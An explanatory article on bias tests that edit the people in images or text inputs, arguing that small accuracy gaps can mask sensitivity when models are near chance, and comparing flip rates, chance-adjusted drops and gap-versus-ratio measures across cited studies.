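# Measuring bias in multimodal models with edited inputs: how low accuracy can pass for fairness

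## How a bias test with edited inputs works

To test whether an AI system treats people differently by race, gender, age or culture, evaluators often take an input that shows or describes a person, change the group the person appears to belong to, and compare the system's answers to the two versions. Many of these tests now involve multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. Such models can answer questions about a picture, caption it or write a story from it (Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2024, *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*).

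Evaluators usually summarize the experiment as a difference in accuracy, and readers tend to take a small difference as a sign of fairness. A small difference can also occur because the model had few correct answers to lose. Suppose that editing the people in the images lowers Model A's accuracy from 80 to 68 percent and Model B's from 24 to 18 percent. Model B's smaller drop makes it look fairer, but the edits may have changed its answers more often than they changed Model A's. To tell which model is fairer, we need to define a few terms and check exactly what the evaluators counted.

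### Why evaluators edit inputs

Groups in photographs differ in more than group membership, which makes it hard to isolate the cause of a difference in error rates. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) found that almost none of the light-skinned women in a well-known set of portraits of parliamentarians from Scandinavia and Africa had short hair. If software misjudges the gender of dark-skinned women more often, the portraits alone cannot show whether the cause is skin or hair. So they generated faces in which they could vary skin tone, hair length, age and other traits separately. Tests on the portraits had pointed to biases by gender and skin colour, while tests on the generated faces pointed to biases by gender, hair length, age and facial hair.

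*Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) explains that an evaluator who uses found photographs can conclude that accuracy differs between women and men in that dataset. Changing one attribute at a time lets the evaluator make the stronger claim that gender affects accuracy.

The same problem affects tests of multimodal models, since background, clothing, pose and lighting all vary with race and gender in real pictures. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, edited only the faces in 48 photographs and asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess each person's salary bracket. They scored how far the guesses for each group differed from the guesses overall. The score for Black people was 3.9 on the edited photographs and 19.4 on an earlier collection of uncontrolled photographs. When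 the model guessed education instead, their score was higher on the edited photographs (4.9) than on the uncontrolled ones (2.5). The two collections differ in other ways, so background and clothing don't explain all of the difference in scores, but uncontrolled photographs can evidently make a model look either more or less biased than it is.

### One test from start to finish

A demographic edit changes a person's apparent race, gender, age or culture in an input and is meant to leave everything else the same. The benchmark in *GeoBiaset* (Niccoli, Dani and colleagues, 2026) is a convenient example because the model has to work out where in the world a photograph comes from, a question that has nothing to do with the person in it.

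Evaluators begin with inputs that have a known answer. Niccoli and colleagues used photographs with recorded GPS coordinates, divided the world into seven areas and chose 47 scenes from each, 329 in all. They left out pictures that already had a person in the foreground.

Next comes the edit. An image generator receives the scene, a photograph of a face and an instruction that names a race, a gender and an age, along with a request to keep the background and lighting as they were. Seven racial categories, two genders and two clothing conditions (no instruction about clothes, or clothes associated with the group) give 28 versions of every scene. Picture a street in Lisbon, now with an East Asian woman standing in it. The street is still in Lisbon, so the correct answer has not moved. (Since the original street had nobody in the foreground, some of any change may come from the arrival of a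 person of whatever race.)

A person or a program then has to check the edited images. Niccoli and colleagues had a second model look for extra limbs, missing body parts and people too small to notice, and they regenerated the pictures it flagged. Other teams measure the pixels. The procedure in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) accepts an edit only if enough changed inside the target region and little changed outside it. Human checkers can be much stricter. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026), Jung, Yu and colleagues edited the apparent sex of people in 720 celebrity photographs and showed each pair of images to five annotators, and only 230 pairs passed.

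The model now gets the same question, in the same words, about the original and the edited picture. In this benchmark, the multimodal models must return a latitude and longitude, and the prompt includes an instruction to give a best guess even when uncertain, which discourages non-answers on hard scenes. The evaluators then score both answers by the same rule. One common rule counts a guess as correct at the continent level if it is within 2,500 kilometres of the true location.

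### Four outcomes for every pair

Original accuracy, *a*, is the share of unedited inputs that the model answers correctly. Edited accuracy, *b*, is the share for edited inputs. The accuracy gap is *a* − *b*, in percentage points. These are the numbers most readers see, but they don't show how often each of the four possible outcomes occurs for a pair of inputs: the model gets both right, only the original right, only the edited one right, or both wrong.

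Here is how the invented Models A and B might have produced their gaps over 100 pairs if they were asked which of the seven areas a scene comes from.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 66 | 14 |
| Only original right | 14 | 10 |
| Only edited right | 2 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 18 | 72 |
| *of these, pairs with two different wrong answers* | *4* | *36* |
| Original accuracy (*a*) | 80% | 24% |
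| Edited accuracy (*b*) | 68% | 18% |
| Accuracy gap (*a* − *b*) | 12 points | 6 points |
| Flip rate | 20% | 50% |

The arithmetic behind the gap is short. Original accuracy is the "both right" share plus the "only original right" share. Edited accuracy is the "both right" share plus the "only edited right" share. Subtract one from the other and "both right" drops out:

*a* − *b* = (only original right) − (only edited right)

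For Model A that is 14 − 2, and for Model B it is 10 − 4, so every answer that an edit happens to correct cancels one that it spoils. Niccoli and colleagues measure the two effects separately. POPI-Distraction is the share of initially correct predictions that become wrong when the person is inserted, and POPI-Help is the share of initially wrong predictions that become right. They rightly do not treat a high POPI-Help as a good result, because a stranger in the foreground is no evidence of where the street is, and a model that improves because of the stranger is still relying on irrelevant information.

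The "both wrong" row does not enter the gap. If a model places the Lisbon street in South America and then, after the edit, in East Asia, its answer has changed but its accuracy is still zero. The flip rate includes such cases because it is the share of original and edited pairs on which the model's answer changes, whether or not either answer is right. Model B's flip rate is 10 + 4 + 36, or half of all pairs, compared with a fifth for Model A.

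Evaluators usually want to measure sensitivity, meaning how strongly an edit changes what a model would otherwise have answered, whatever its accuracy. The flip rate measures this more closely than the gap does, although some flips may be noise that would have appeared without any edit. The flip rate is always at least as large as the gap, since each point of gap requires at least one point of changed answers, but the gap can be zero even when the model changes its answer every time.

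The chance level, written *g*, is the accuracy expected from guessing without using the input. With equal numbers of scenes from seven areas, a model that names the same area every time is right on one scene in seven, or about 14 percent. Model B's edited accuracy of 18 percent is not much higher. The chance level depends on the question and the scoring rule. It is a third for a question with three equally likely options, and close to zero for placing a photograph within a kilometre of the right spot.

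### Three kinds of question

What an accuracy gap means, if anything, depends on what the evaluators ask about the edited picture. For example, they might edit a photograph of a man on a street to show a woman instead. The correct answer to "Where is this street?" stays the same. The correct answer to "Could the US military draft apply to this person?" changes, because the draft has historically applied only to men. "Does this person look well paid?" has no correct answer in either version.

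The accuracy gap suits questions like the one about the street, where the edit should not change the correct answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which introduced a widely applicable way of testing language models, calls this design an "invariance test". In *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists*, Irawan, Hanif and colleagues (2025) built a cultural invariance test by adding a foreign flag or landmark to pictures of 243 dishes, garments and musical instruments, then asking for each item's name and country of origin. Adobo's country of origin stays the same when a Brazilian flag is placed next to it, for example. Any fall in accuracy on such a test is a fault, and evaluators can compute a flip rate even for pictures whose correct answer they do not know.

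The accuracy gap is misleading for the draft question, where the edit should change the answer. *Beyond Accuracy* calls a test with edits that should change the answer in a particular way a "directional expectation test". A model that ignores gender and answers "yes" to both pictures is right about the man and wrong about the woman. Over many such pairs, its accuracy gap is 100 points and its flip rate is zero. If half of the edits go from woman to man instead, the gap also falls to zero, though the model is no better. Here evaluators should count how often the model gets both pictures right, which requires it to change its answer.

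Too few benchmarks include questions that require a model to distinguish between groups. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treated ignoring group membership as the ideal. In response, they wrote 16,000 questions, half of which require the model to distinguish between groups. One describes a shop that bans head coverings for its staff and asks which item it might refuse to let an interviewee wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. Models did poorly on the questions that called for a distinction. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suspect that models default to equal treatment because it is the easier rule to apply. They had models first decide whether group membership mattered and then answer, and this procedure scored highest in 28 of 40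 combinations of model and benchmark.

An edit can change the correct answer without involving demographics. In *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026), researchers had a model pick a wrong option in a multiple-choice question about a picture and write instructions for one local edit that would make that option correct. Tests with edits like this can show whether a model responds to what is in the image when it should.

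The remaining tests ask models for judgments about a person. Chen and colleagues showed models two versions of one photograph, with different faces, and asked who appeared to earn more, who seemed better educated and whom the user would feel more comfortable approaching. Both versions come from the same original and no fact distinguishes them, so evaluators can't mark the answers right or wrong or calculate an accuracy gap. They can only count the models' choices or, where they ask for a salary figure, compare the averages.

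One way around this is to count declining to judge as the correct answer. Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet (2026), in *Melange*, generated scenes with two people, asked questions such as which one was the secretary, and accepted only "unknown". The resulting score measures willingness to abstain. As Rezaei and colleagues acknowledge, a model can also do well because it abstains from everything or cannot make out the picture.

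### Where the idea comes from

Social scientists first ran this experiment on people. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025) describes a study in which science faculty received résumés for a laboratory manager's job that differed only in the applicant's name, John or Jennifer. The faculty favoured John.

In machine learning the standard reference is Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. On their definition, a decision is fair to an individual if it would be the same in a world where that individual belonged to a different demographic group. Formally, for every possible prediction *y* and every alternative group *a′*,

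P(Ŷ<sub>A←a</sub>(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ<sub>A←a′</sub>(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here only, *a* stands for a group, not for original accuracy. A is the protected attribute, X the other observed facts about the person, U the unobserved background factors, and Ŷ the prediction. The arrow means setting the attribute to a given value and letting everything it causes change with it.

Counterfactual fairness also accounts for what else might differ if a person belonged to another group, which an image editor can't fully reproduce. In one of Kusner and colleagues' examples, members of a certain race are more likely to drive red cars but no more likely to have accidents. An insurer that charges extra for red cars treats them unfairly even if it never uses race, because the same person might drive a different car if they were of another race. An edited photograph changes the driver's face but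 not the car, so passing a test with edited images is a weaker result than full counterfactual fairness.

The definition also does not require accuracy. Kusner and colleagues describe it as "agnostic with respect to how good a predictor" is, and a predictor that gives everyone the same answer satisfies the equation. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that the definition is much the same as requiring equal rates of each prediction across groups. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rebuts this argument. The dispute matters little here, because a predictor that gives everyone the same answer satisfies both counterfactual fairness and demographic parity.

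Applied to pairs of images, the definition gives the flip rate, the share of pairs on which the model's answer changes. Jung and colleagues call this "counterfactual disparity". *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, describes the same idea for individuals as the "Unfairness Score", the fraction of people whose predicted label would change with their demographic group. Jung and colleagues' ordinary hair-colour classifier was right on 95.5 percent of the standard test photographs but changed its answer on 10.3 percent of the edited pairs.

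Image sets for such tests appeared soon after the definition. Denton and colleagues attempted one in 2019. Joo and Kärkkäinen (*Gender Slopes*, 2020) made more than 300,000 altered versions of 64,500 web photographs, shifting faces by degrees from masculine to feminine, and recorded how often commercial image-labelling services returned labels such as "nurse". Howard, Madasu and colleagues (*SocialCounterfactuals*, 2024) generated about 5.4 million images, filtered them to about 171,000 captioned pictures, and checked whether a neutral search for an occupation returned too many people of one race and gender. Neither measure requires a correct answer. Evaluators can also measure accuracy if they choose questions that have correct answers, as Balakrishnan and colleagues did with faces, and Irawan and colleagues and Niccoli and colleagues later did with multimodal models.

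## Why a model with low accuracy shows a small gap

When an evaluator takes a small accuracy gap as evidence of fairness, the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The model's accuracy gap is small.
2. A biased model would have a large gap.
3. So the model is not biased.

"Biased" here means only that a demographic edit changes the model's answers to questions that the edit should not affect. The argument is that a biased model would have a large gap, this model has a small one, and so it is not biased. This is logically valid, and anyone can check the size of the gap by counting. But the first premise is doubtful, because it holds only if the model gives enough correct answers that the edit could make wrong.

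Suppose a teacher wants to know whether noise in the corridor distracts the pupils, and gives them one test in a quiet room and a similar test in a noisy one. If both tests are in a language the pupils can't read, the scores will be about the same, so the teacher will learn nothing about the effect of the noise.

Some test designers avoid this problem by measuring the drop in accuracy only on items the model already answers correctly. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) examines whether reasoning models still solve a problem after someone rewords it, adds typos or inserts distracting details. It classifies a problem only if the model solves the original version every time. The model counts as robust on that problem if its accuracy falls by no more than 10 points under the most damaging rewrite, and its success counts as "spurious" if accuracy falls by 25 points or more.

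### Deriving the floor effect

A little algebra shows how much low accuracy shrinks the gap. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions, meaning that the input reliably leads it to the right answer, and guesses the rest. Its guesses are right at the chance level, *g*. Original accuracy is then

*a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*

Now suppose the edit destroys a share *s* of what the model knows, and the model guesses on those questions too. It still knows *k*(1 − *s*) of the answers, so edited accuracy is

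*b* = *k*(1 − *s*) + [1 − *k*(1 − *s*)]*g*

Subtracting the second from the first leaves *a* − *b* = *sk*(1 − *g*). The equation for original accuracy rearranges to *k*(1 − *g*) = *a* − *g*, which gives

*a* − *b* = *s*(*a* − *g*)

The gap is therefore the model's sensitivity, *s*, multiplied by how far its original accuracy exceeds chance. When the original accuracy, *a*, is close to chance, *g*, the gap is close to zero for any value of *s*. This is a floor effect, in which a measured difference shrinks because scores are already near their minimum.

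In this example, the invented Models A and B have new scores on a test of 100 questions. Each question has four equally likely options, so *g* is 25 percent.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers known before the edit | 80 | 16 |
| Lucky guesses before the edit | 5 | 21 |
| **Original accuracy (*a*)** | **85%** | **37%** |
| Share of known answers destroyed (*s*) | 20% | 50% |
| Answers known after the edit | 64 | 8 |
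| Lucky guesses after the edit | 9 | 23 |
| **Edited accuracy (*b*)** | **73%** | **31%** |
| **Accuracy gap (*a* − *b*)** | **12 points** | **6 points** |

The edit removes half of Model B's above-chance accuracy and only a fifth of Model A's, but Model B's gap is half the size of Model A's. Model B's gap could never exceed 12 points, because its original accuracy is only 12 points above chance. Even if the edit reduced Model B's accuracy to chance, its gap would only equal Model A's.

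The smaller gap is also harder to detect. Suppose both models make new guesses after the edit. Model B guesses on more than 80 questions each time, so luck alone shifts its gap by about 6 points (one standard deviation), as much as the gap itself. Luck shifts Model A's gap by about 3 points, roughly a quarter of its size. An evaluator who checks for statistical significance would probably report that the edit affected Model A but not Model B.

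### The same models on an easier and a harder benchmark

Published results show a similar pattern with damaged images instead of demographic edits. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested nine multimodal models on images corrupted in 133 ways, including blur, noise, rotation and inverted colours. On MMBench, a broad test of perception and reasoning, the models scored 85 to 91 percent with clean images, and the worst corruption lowered each score by 26 to 34 points. On MMMU-Pro, a test of professional-level knowledge, they scored 31 to 42 percent with clean images, and the worst corruption lowered each score by 6 to 15 points. Judged only by these drops, the models seem to handle damaged images better when the questions are harder.

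Saxena and colleagues also ran both benchmarks without images, which shows how much accuracy there was to lose. For Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, the images raised accuracy on MMBench by 48.2 points, and the worst corruption lowered it by 26.3, leaving nearly half of the benefit intact. On MMMU-Pro, the harder benchmark, the images added only 7.1 points and the worst corruption removed 7.4, so the damaged images were useless to the model. Picking the worst of 133 results exaggerates the damage somewhat, especially on MMMU-Pro, where the sample was 532 questions, and the two benchmarks test different skills. Even so, the smaller drop on MMMU-Pro should not be read as greater robustness.

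The scores without images also show that the floor can be higher than the chance level. Questions in this version of MMMU-Pro have ten options, so random guessing would give 10 percent, but Qwen3-VL-4B got about 24 percent right from the text alone. Editing a picture has little effect on answers that never depended on it, so in a test like this the room for a gap is smaller than *a* − *g*.

### When the edit favours one wrong answer

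The formula assumes that a model either can answer a question or guesses at chance, that the edit never supplies a right answer, and that the model guesses at chance on any question the edit stops it from answering. Real models can often rule out some options without identifying the right one. A model that rules out two wrong options out of four, then guesses between the other two, will be right half the time on such questions. The gap then no longer equals *s*(*a* − *g*) exactly, but it still can't exceed *a* − *g* as long as the edit can do no worse than reduce the model to guessing at chance.

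An edit lowers accuracy more if it steers the model to a particular wrong answer than if it leaves the model to guess. Suppose the edit steers the model this way whenever it destroys a known answer. The model then gets none of those questions right by luck, and the gap grows to *sk*, which equals *s*(*a* − *g*)/(1 − *g*). The gap is now 16 points for Model A and 8 for Model B, so Model B still looks better.

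The ranking changes if the edit also overrides guesses. If it replaces a share *s* of all right answers, including lucky guesses, with wrong ones, the gap is *sa*. The gap is then 17 points for Model A and 18.5 for Model B, so Model B, the more sensitive model, now has the larger gap. The lowest possible edited accuracy also falls from the chance level to zero, because the edit can steer a model to the wrong answer every time. Edited accuracy well below chance is a sign of such steering.

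But steering does not always lead to a wrong answer. In a photo-location test, Niccoli and colleagues looked at predictions that originally fell outside the region they associated with the inserted person's race. After the edit, 16 to 24 percent of these predictions moved into that region, depending on which of four multimodal models made them. Some would have moved there by chance. But models also identified the continent more accurately for some racial groups when the inserted person's race matched the region where the photograph was taken. If the answer an edit favours is right as often as a guess would be, the gap is again *s*(*a* − *g*) and the full floor effect applies.

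### Four ways to get a gap near zero

Models that behave very differently can all show a gap near zero. The figures below are for a test with four options, each correct equally often.

| Behaviour | Original accuracy | Accuracy gap | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable correct answers | High | About 0 | About 0 |
| Random guessing | 25% | About 0 | 75% |
| One constant answer | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Losses cancelled by gains (20 of each per 100 pairs) | Any from 20% to 80% | 0 | 40% or more |

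A small gap can come from guessing as well as from the stable, correct answers people usually have in mind when they read it as fairness. A model that guesses has no gap, but it gives the same answer to both versions of a question only one time in four. Over 100 pairs, it goes from right to wrong about 19 times, from wrong to right about 19 times, and from one wrong answer to another about 37 times, and the edit causes none of these changes. Even models that aren't guessing can change an answer when given the same input twice. *Instability Floors* (2026), an audit of AI agents on clinical cases, put the rate for one model at about 7 percent.

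If Models A and B guess afresh after the edit, their flip rates are 27 and 69 percent. Model B, the more sensitive model, has the higher flip rate, but largely because of guessing. Of its 69 flips per 100 questions, 63 are on questions where it was already guessing, and the edit accounts for only 6.

A model that picks the third option every time is as inaccurate as the guesser but never flips. Neither the gap nor the flip rate distinguishes it from a model that gets everything right, so evaluators also have to check accuracy. In *BELIEFSIM*, Borah, Khan and colleagues (2026) found similar flip rates in models with very different accuracy. They had language models predict whether a person would believe a news claim, then swapped one detail about the person, such as male for female, and counted the predictions that changed. Mistral-7B had the lowest flip rate, and Qwen2.5-14B was also comparatively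 stable. On one set of claims, Qwen matched people's real judgments 96 percent of the time and Mistral 70 percent. On another set, Mistral was right only 56 percent of the time when choosing between two options. Mistral may not have been giving a constant answer, but its low flip rate does not show that it predicted well. Borah and colleagues also warn that low flip rates do not guarantee fairness.

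Some robustness scores even rate a model that always fails as perfectly robust. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *The Mighty ToRR*, asked 14 language models questions about tables and presented each table in 35 ways. They calculated robustness as one minus the difference between a model's best and worst scores on each question, averaged over all questions. A model that fails a question all 35 times has a difference of zero, so it counts as perfectly robust on that question. On a set of finance questions, Llama 3.1 8B had the highest robustness score, 0.63, with an accuracy of 4 percent. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest accuracy, 47 percent, and a robustness score of 0.59.

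Weak models probably resemble the guesser more often than the constant answerer, at least on text. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) checked whether nine language models gave the same answer, right or wrong, under 24 variations of a prompt. On film reviews, where the models were 95 to 97 percent accurate, they gave the same answer all 24 times for 81 to 94 percent of the examples. Agreement fell along with accuracy on harder tests, and across six datasets accuracy explained 92 percent of the variation in agreement. The variations included different random settings as well as wording, so this is a strict measure of stability. The results suggest that even when a weak model has a small gap, many of its answers may change when the input is edited.

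Losses and gains can cancel in fairly capable models too. In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked three multimodal models to find the right button or field in screenshots of web pages. Changing the pages' visual style and the order of the buttons altered 698 of 4,680 outcomes. Of these, 378 hits became misses and 320 misses became hits, so accuracy fell by only about 1 point, which could easily have been chance. Shrinking the pages to 70 percent of their size altered 726 outcomes, but 485 of those were for the worse, and accuracy fell by about 5 points. Wang and colleagues counted only changes between hit and miss, not moves from one wrong button to another, so the flip rate as defined here may well have been higher.

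A demographic edit could produce the same cancellation if it made some questions easier and others harder. In the photograph test, for instance, a person who matches the region can help the model, but the same person would mislead it in a scene from elsewhere. Pooling the two kinds of scene will give a smaller gap than the mismatched scenes alone.

### A constant answer in practice

In *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, Elobaid (2026) tested four models that accept text, images, audio and video. One task was to say what a person in a video clip was doing, given six options such as standing, sitting and waving. When Elobaid compared accuracy across age groups, genders and skin tones, the standard deviation between groups was never above 2.3 points, and the paper concludes that performance on video was relatively balanced. But it also reports that the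 models answered "standing" for 65.6 to 88.3 percent of the clips.

The study compares natural groups (different people in different clips) without edits, so it has no flip rate. But the small differences have a similar explanation. A model that always answers "standing" is right whenever the person is standing. If women and men stand in similar shares of the clips, its accuracy will be similar for both, even if it ignores the video.

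None of the four models gave the same answer for every clip on this task. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right on 84 percent of the clips, which is possible only if many of the people were standing and it also recognized some of the other actions. Phi-4 Multimodal came closer to a constant answer. It answered "standing" most often and was right on 62 percent.

A purer case is a task about how much of the person's body was visible, where Qwen 2.5 Omni answered "upper body" for every clip. It was right for 48.7 percent of women and 48.1 percent of men, so by the usual measure it was almost perfectly fair. Elobaid attributes part of the low accuracy to overlapping categories, since a clip that shows the full body also shows the upper body. The video tasks also had only 20 samples per group, too few to show that any two groups are equal to within a few points.

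Repeating one answer led to large accuracy gaps when the correct answer depended on the group. Elobaid asked the models to rate skin tone in photographs from 1 to 6 and accepted answers within one step of the correct one. On one dataset, Qwen answered 3 for 99.8 percent of the images. Its accuracy was 100 percent for people with skin tones 2, 3 and 4, and zero for those with skin tones 1, 5 and 6. A constant answer makes a model look fair only if that answer is right equally often in every group. A test with edited inputs always meets this condition when both versions of each input have the same correct answer.

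### Why very easy questions are a problem too

Very easy questions can also make a model look less sensitive than it is. This is a ceiling effect, the counterpart of the floor effect. A model with nearly perfect accuracy has almost no room to improve, so gains from an edit can't appear in its score. There is plenty of room for losses, since *a* − *g* is about as large as it can be, but few occur because the evidence for the right answer is too strong for the edit to overturn.

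Suppose a model picks the option with the highest score, and the right answer leads the second-highest option by *m* points. An edit that reduces this lead by *d* points changes the model's answer only if *d* is greater than *m*. A 2-point reduction would therefore change the answer if the lead were 1 point, but not if it were 5. The edit influences the model equally in both cases, but on a test of easy questions, where the leads are large, the gap and the flip rate would both be close to zero.

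*The Illusion of Grounding* (2026), which also made no demographic edits, shows that easy inputs can hide large differences between models. Four models that answer questions from images and retrieved documents scored between 92.5 and 94.2 percent on clean inputs, but between 41.3 and 59.9 percent under adverse conditions. Blurring the image and adding misleading documents together lowered every model's score by more than the sum of the drops from each change alone. This would be expected if the first change removed most of the right answer's lead and the second then put a wrong answer ahead.

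Tests that edit people into pictures provide some evidence of the same thing. Niccoli and colleagues tested GeoCLIP, a system built specifically to locate photographs, on scenes with and without a recognizable landmark. Inserting a person made 26.0 percent of its initially correct predictions wrong in scenes with a landmark and 33.2 percent in scenes without one. A floor effect can't explain this difference, because both figures count only predictions that were initially correct. A benchmark full of famous buildings would make the system look less sensitive to people than it is on ordinary streets.

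A single weak model can also show floor and ceiling effects together. It has little accuracy to lose, and the few questions it gets right are likely to be the easiest ones, where an edit is least likely to change the answer. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* restricts the test to problems that a model always solves, which deals with guessing but tends to favour easy problems. The most informative questions are those that a model gets right by a narrow margin. If a test contains few of them, correcting for original accuracy afterwards cannot make up for the shortage.

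## Measures that take original accuracy into account

On the four-option test, Model A's accuracy fell from 85 to 73 percent and Model B's fell from 37 to 31 percent. B therefore has the smaller gap, even though it is the more sensitive model. Evaluators can correct for B's lower original accuracy in several ways, but the corrections measure different things, and all of them can mislead.

Accuracy also limits the flip rate, so switching from the gap to the flip rate doesn't solve the problem. Two different answers to the same question can't both be right, so every flip involves at least one wrong answer. The flip rate therefore can't exceed (1 − *a*) + (1 − *b*), which is 42 percent for Model A and no limit for Model B. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) derives a similar cap for language models that answer multiple-choice questions with the options in different orders.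 Across 41 models and 12 benchmarks, flip rates fell steeply as accuracy rose (a rank correlation of −0.95), even where the cap had no effect. Weak models therefore tend to have small gaps and high flip rates, and neither measure allows a fair comparison with a strong model.

### Dividing by original accuracy

The relative drop is the accuracy gap divided by original accuracy:

(*a* − *b*) / *a*

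The relative drop is a model's net loss as a share of the answers it originally got right. It is 14 percent for Model A and 16 percent for Model B, so B now correctly appears more sensitive, but only slightly. In the guessing model, where *a* − *b* = *s*(*a* − *g*), the relative drop equals *s*(1 − *g*/*a*). The factor in brackets is 0.71 for Model A and 0.32 for Model B, so the relative drop understates both models' sensitivity, B's much more than A's. Even if the edit reduced B to pure guessing, its relative drop would be only 32 percent.

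Pathak, Marjit and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *LR0.FM* when they tested 66 versions of ten vision-language models on low-resolution images. One model identified aircraft types with 2.7 percent accuracy at full resolution and 1 percent, the same as chance, at the lowest resolution. Its robustness score, the share of original accuracy it kept, was still 37 percent, which was among the highest.

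Subtracting chance from the denominator fixes this example:

(*a* − *b*) / (*a* − *g*)

This chance-adjusted drop is the share of above-chance accuracy that the model lost. It is 100 percent for the aircraft model, 20 percent for Model A and 50 percent for Model B. The results for A and B equal the values of *s* used to build the example.

Whether the chance adjustment is appropriate depends on how the edit affects answers. If the edit overrides lucky guesses as well as knowledge and always steers the model to a wrong answer, the gap is *sa*, and the plain relative drop recovers *s*. Model B's chance-adjusted drop would then be 154 percent. Any value well above 100 percent is a warning sign of such steering.

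The adjustment also depends on choosing the right value of *g*. In the tests with corrupted images, the worst corruption on MMMU-Pro removed only 35 percent of Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy above random guessing, but all of its accuracy above what it scored without images. When an edit changes only the image, accuracy without the image is usually the better value for *g*.

The chance-adjusted drop becomes unstable as *a* nears *g*. Luck alone shifts Model B's gap by about 6 points on a test of 100 questions. Dividing by 12 turns those 6 points into 50, so an estimate of 50 percent could easily have come out as zero or 100. The uncertainty for Model A is about 5 points, and measuring B as precisely would take roughly 10,000 questions. For a model with an original accuracy of 27 percent, one more wrong answer per 100 questions would change the result by 50 points.

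Pathak and colleagues chose to shrink scores near chance instead. They multiply the share of accuracy a model keeps, *b*/*a*, by

1 − e<sup>−200(*a* − *g*)²</sup>

with accuracies written as fractions. The multiplier is close to 1 for a model well above chance and close to zero for one near it. It cuts the aircraft model's robustness from 37 percent to about 2 percent, so a failing model no longer ranks near the top. But a model that scored 2.7 percent both before and after would get about 6 percent, though it had lost nothing. The formula treats a lack of evidence about robustness as evidence of fragility. It would be more accurate to report that the model is too close to chance for anyone to tell.

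Even when chance accuracy is near zero, a measure that divides by accuracy can still correlate with it. In *Robust Onion*, Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) describe the relative form as "independent of absolute performance", but they also report that it rises roughly linearly with accuracy across systems that detect objects in noisy images. More accurate detectors may simply be more robust. There are exceptions, such as a detector whose score on clean images fell from 49 to 16 after fine-tuning on a different task, while the share of that score it kept on pixelated images rose from 62 to 70 percent.

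### When points and ratios disagree

Percentage-point differences and ratios can rank the same models in opposite orders. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) showed eight multimodal models 1,505 photographs of real faces and asked questions about hiring, law enforcement and healthcare. It counted how often each group received an adverse answer, such as "no" when asked whether to interview a qualified candidate, or "suspect" when the options were "police officer", "suspect" and "cannot tell". The study compared photographs of different people rather than edited pairs, but the arithmetic is the same.

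| Model | Comparison | Lower adverse rate | Higher adverse rate | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | Healthcare, Asian and Black people | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.8 points | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | Hiring, women and men | 0.3% | 1.4% | 1.1 points | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Hiring, women and men | 0.8% | 3.5% | 2.7 points | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | Healthcare, women and men | 46.2% | 58.0% | 11.8 points | 1.3 |

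Llama 3.2 Vision has the largest gap and the smallest ratio, and ranking all four models by gap gives the reverse of ranking them by ratio. The gap is closer to a count of the harm. In 1,000 judgments of each gender, Qwen3-VL would give men 11 more adverse answers than women, and Llama would give men 118 more. The ratio shows how unevenly a model distributes its adverse answers between men and women, which Qwen3-VL's gap of 1.1 points does not show.

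When the lower rate is tiny, a ratio can depend on a handful of answers. The photographs included 171 Asian people, and six of the healthcare questions had an adverse option. If the rate pools those questions, 0.1 percent is about one adverse answer in 1,026, and one more would have roughly halved the ninefold ratio. The fivefold hiring ratio is more reliable because it comes from dozens of adverse answers about women and about 200 about men.

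A ratio also depends on which outcome the evaluator counts. Qwen3-VL gave non-adverse answers to 99.7 percent of the hiring questions about women and 98.6 percent of those about men, a ratio of 1.01. The corresponding ratio for Llama in healthcare is 1.28, so Llama now looks worse on both measures. The same problem arises with accuracy. Model B's correct answers fell by a larger percentage than Model A's, but A's wrong answers rose by 80 percent (from 15 to 27 per 100 questions) and B's by only 10 percent (from 63 to 69).

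Gaps and ratios don't reveal when a model treats everyone equally badly. On questions that can't be answered from a face, such as whether someone is a nurse or a doctor, Llama gave an answer other than "cannot tell" 99 percent of the time, and the rate differed by just 0.7 points between groups. Khazaie and colleagues therefore also score "soundness", the share of answers that follow the evidence stated in the question or abstain when there is none. Llama's soundness was 21.9 percent, while the best model, Ovis2.5, scored 93.8 percent.

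### Following individual answers

Everything so far can be calculated from totals. An evaluator who keeps the paired answers can also measure how many right answers the edit spoiled and how many wrong ones it corrected:

loss = (right, then wrong) / (originally right)

gain = (wrong, then right) / (originally wrong)

The accuracy gap combines the two:

*a* − *b* = *a* × loss − (1 − *a*) × gain

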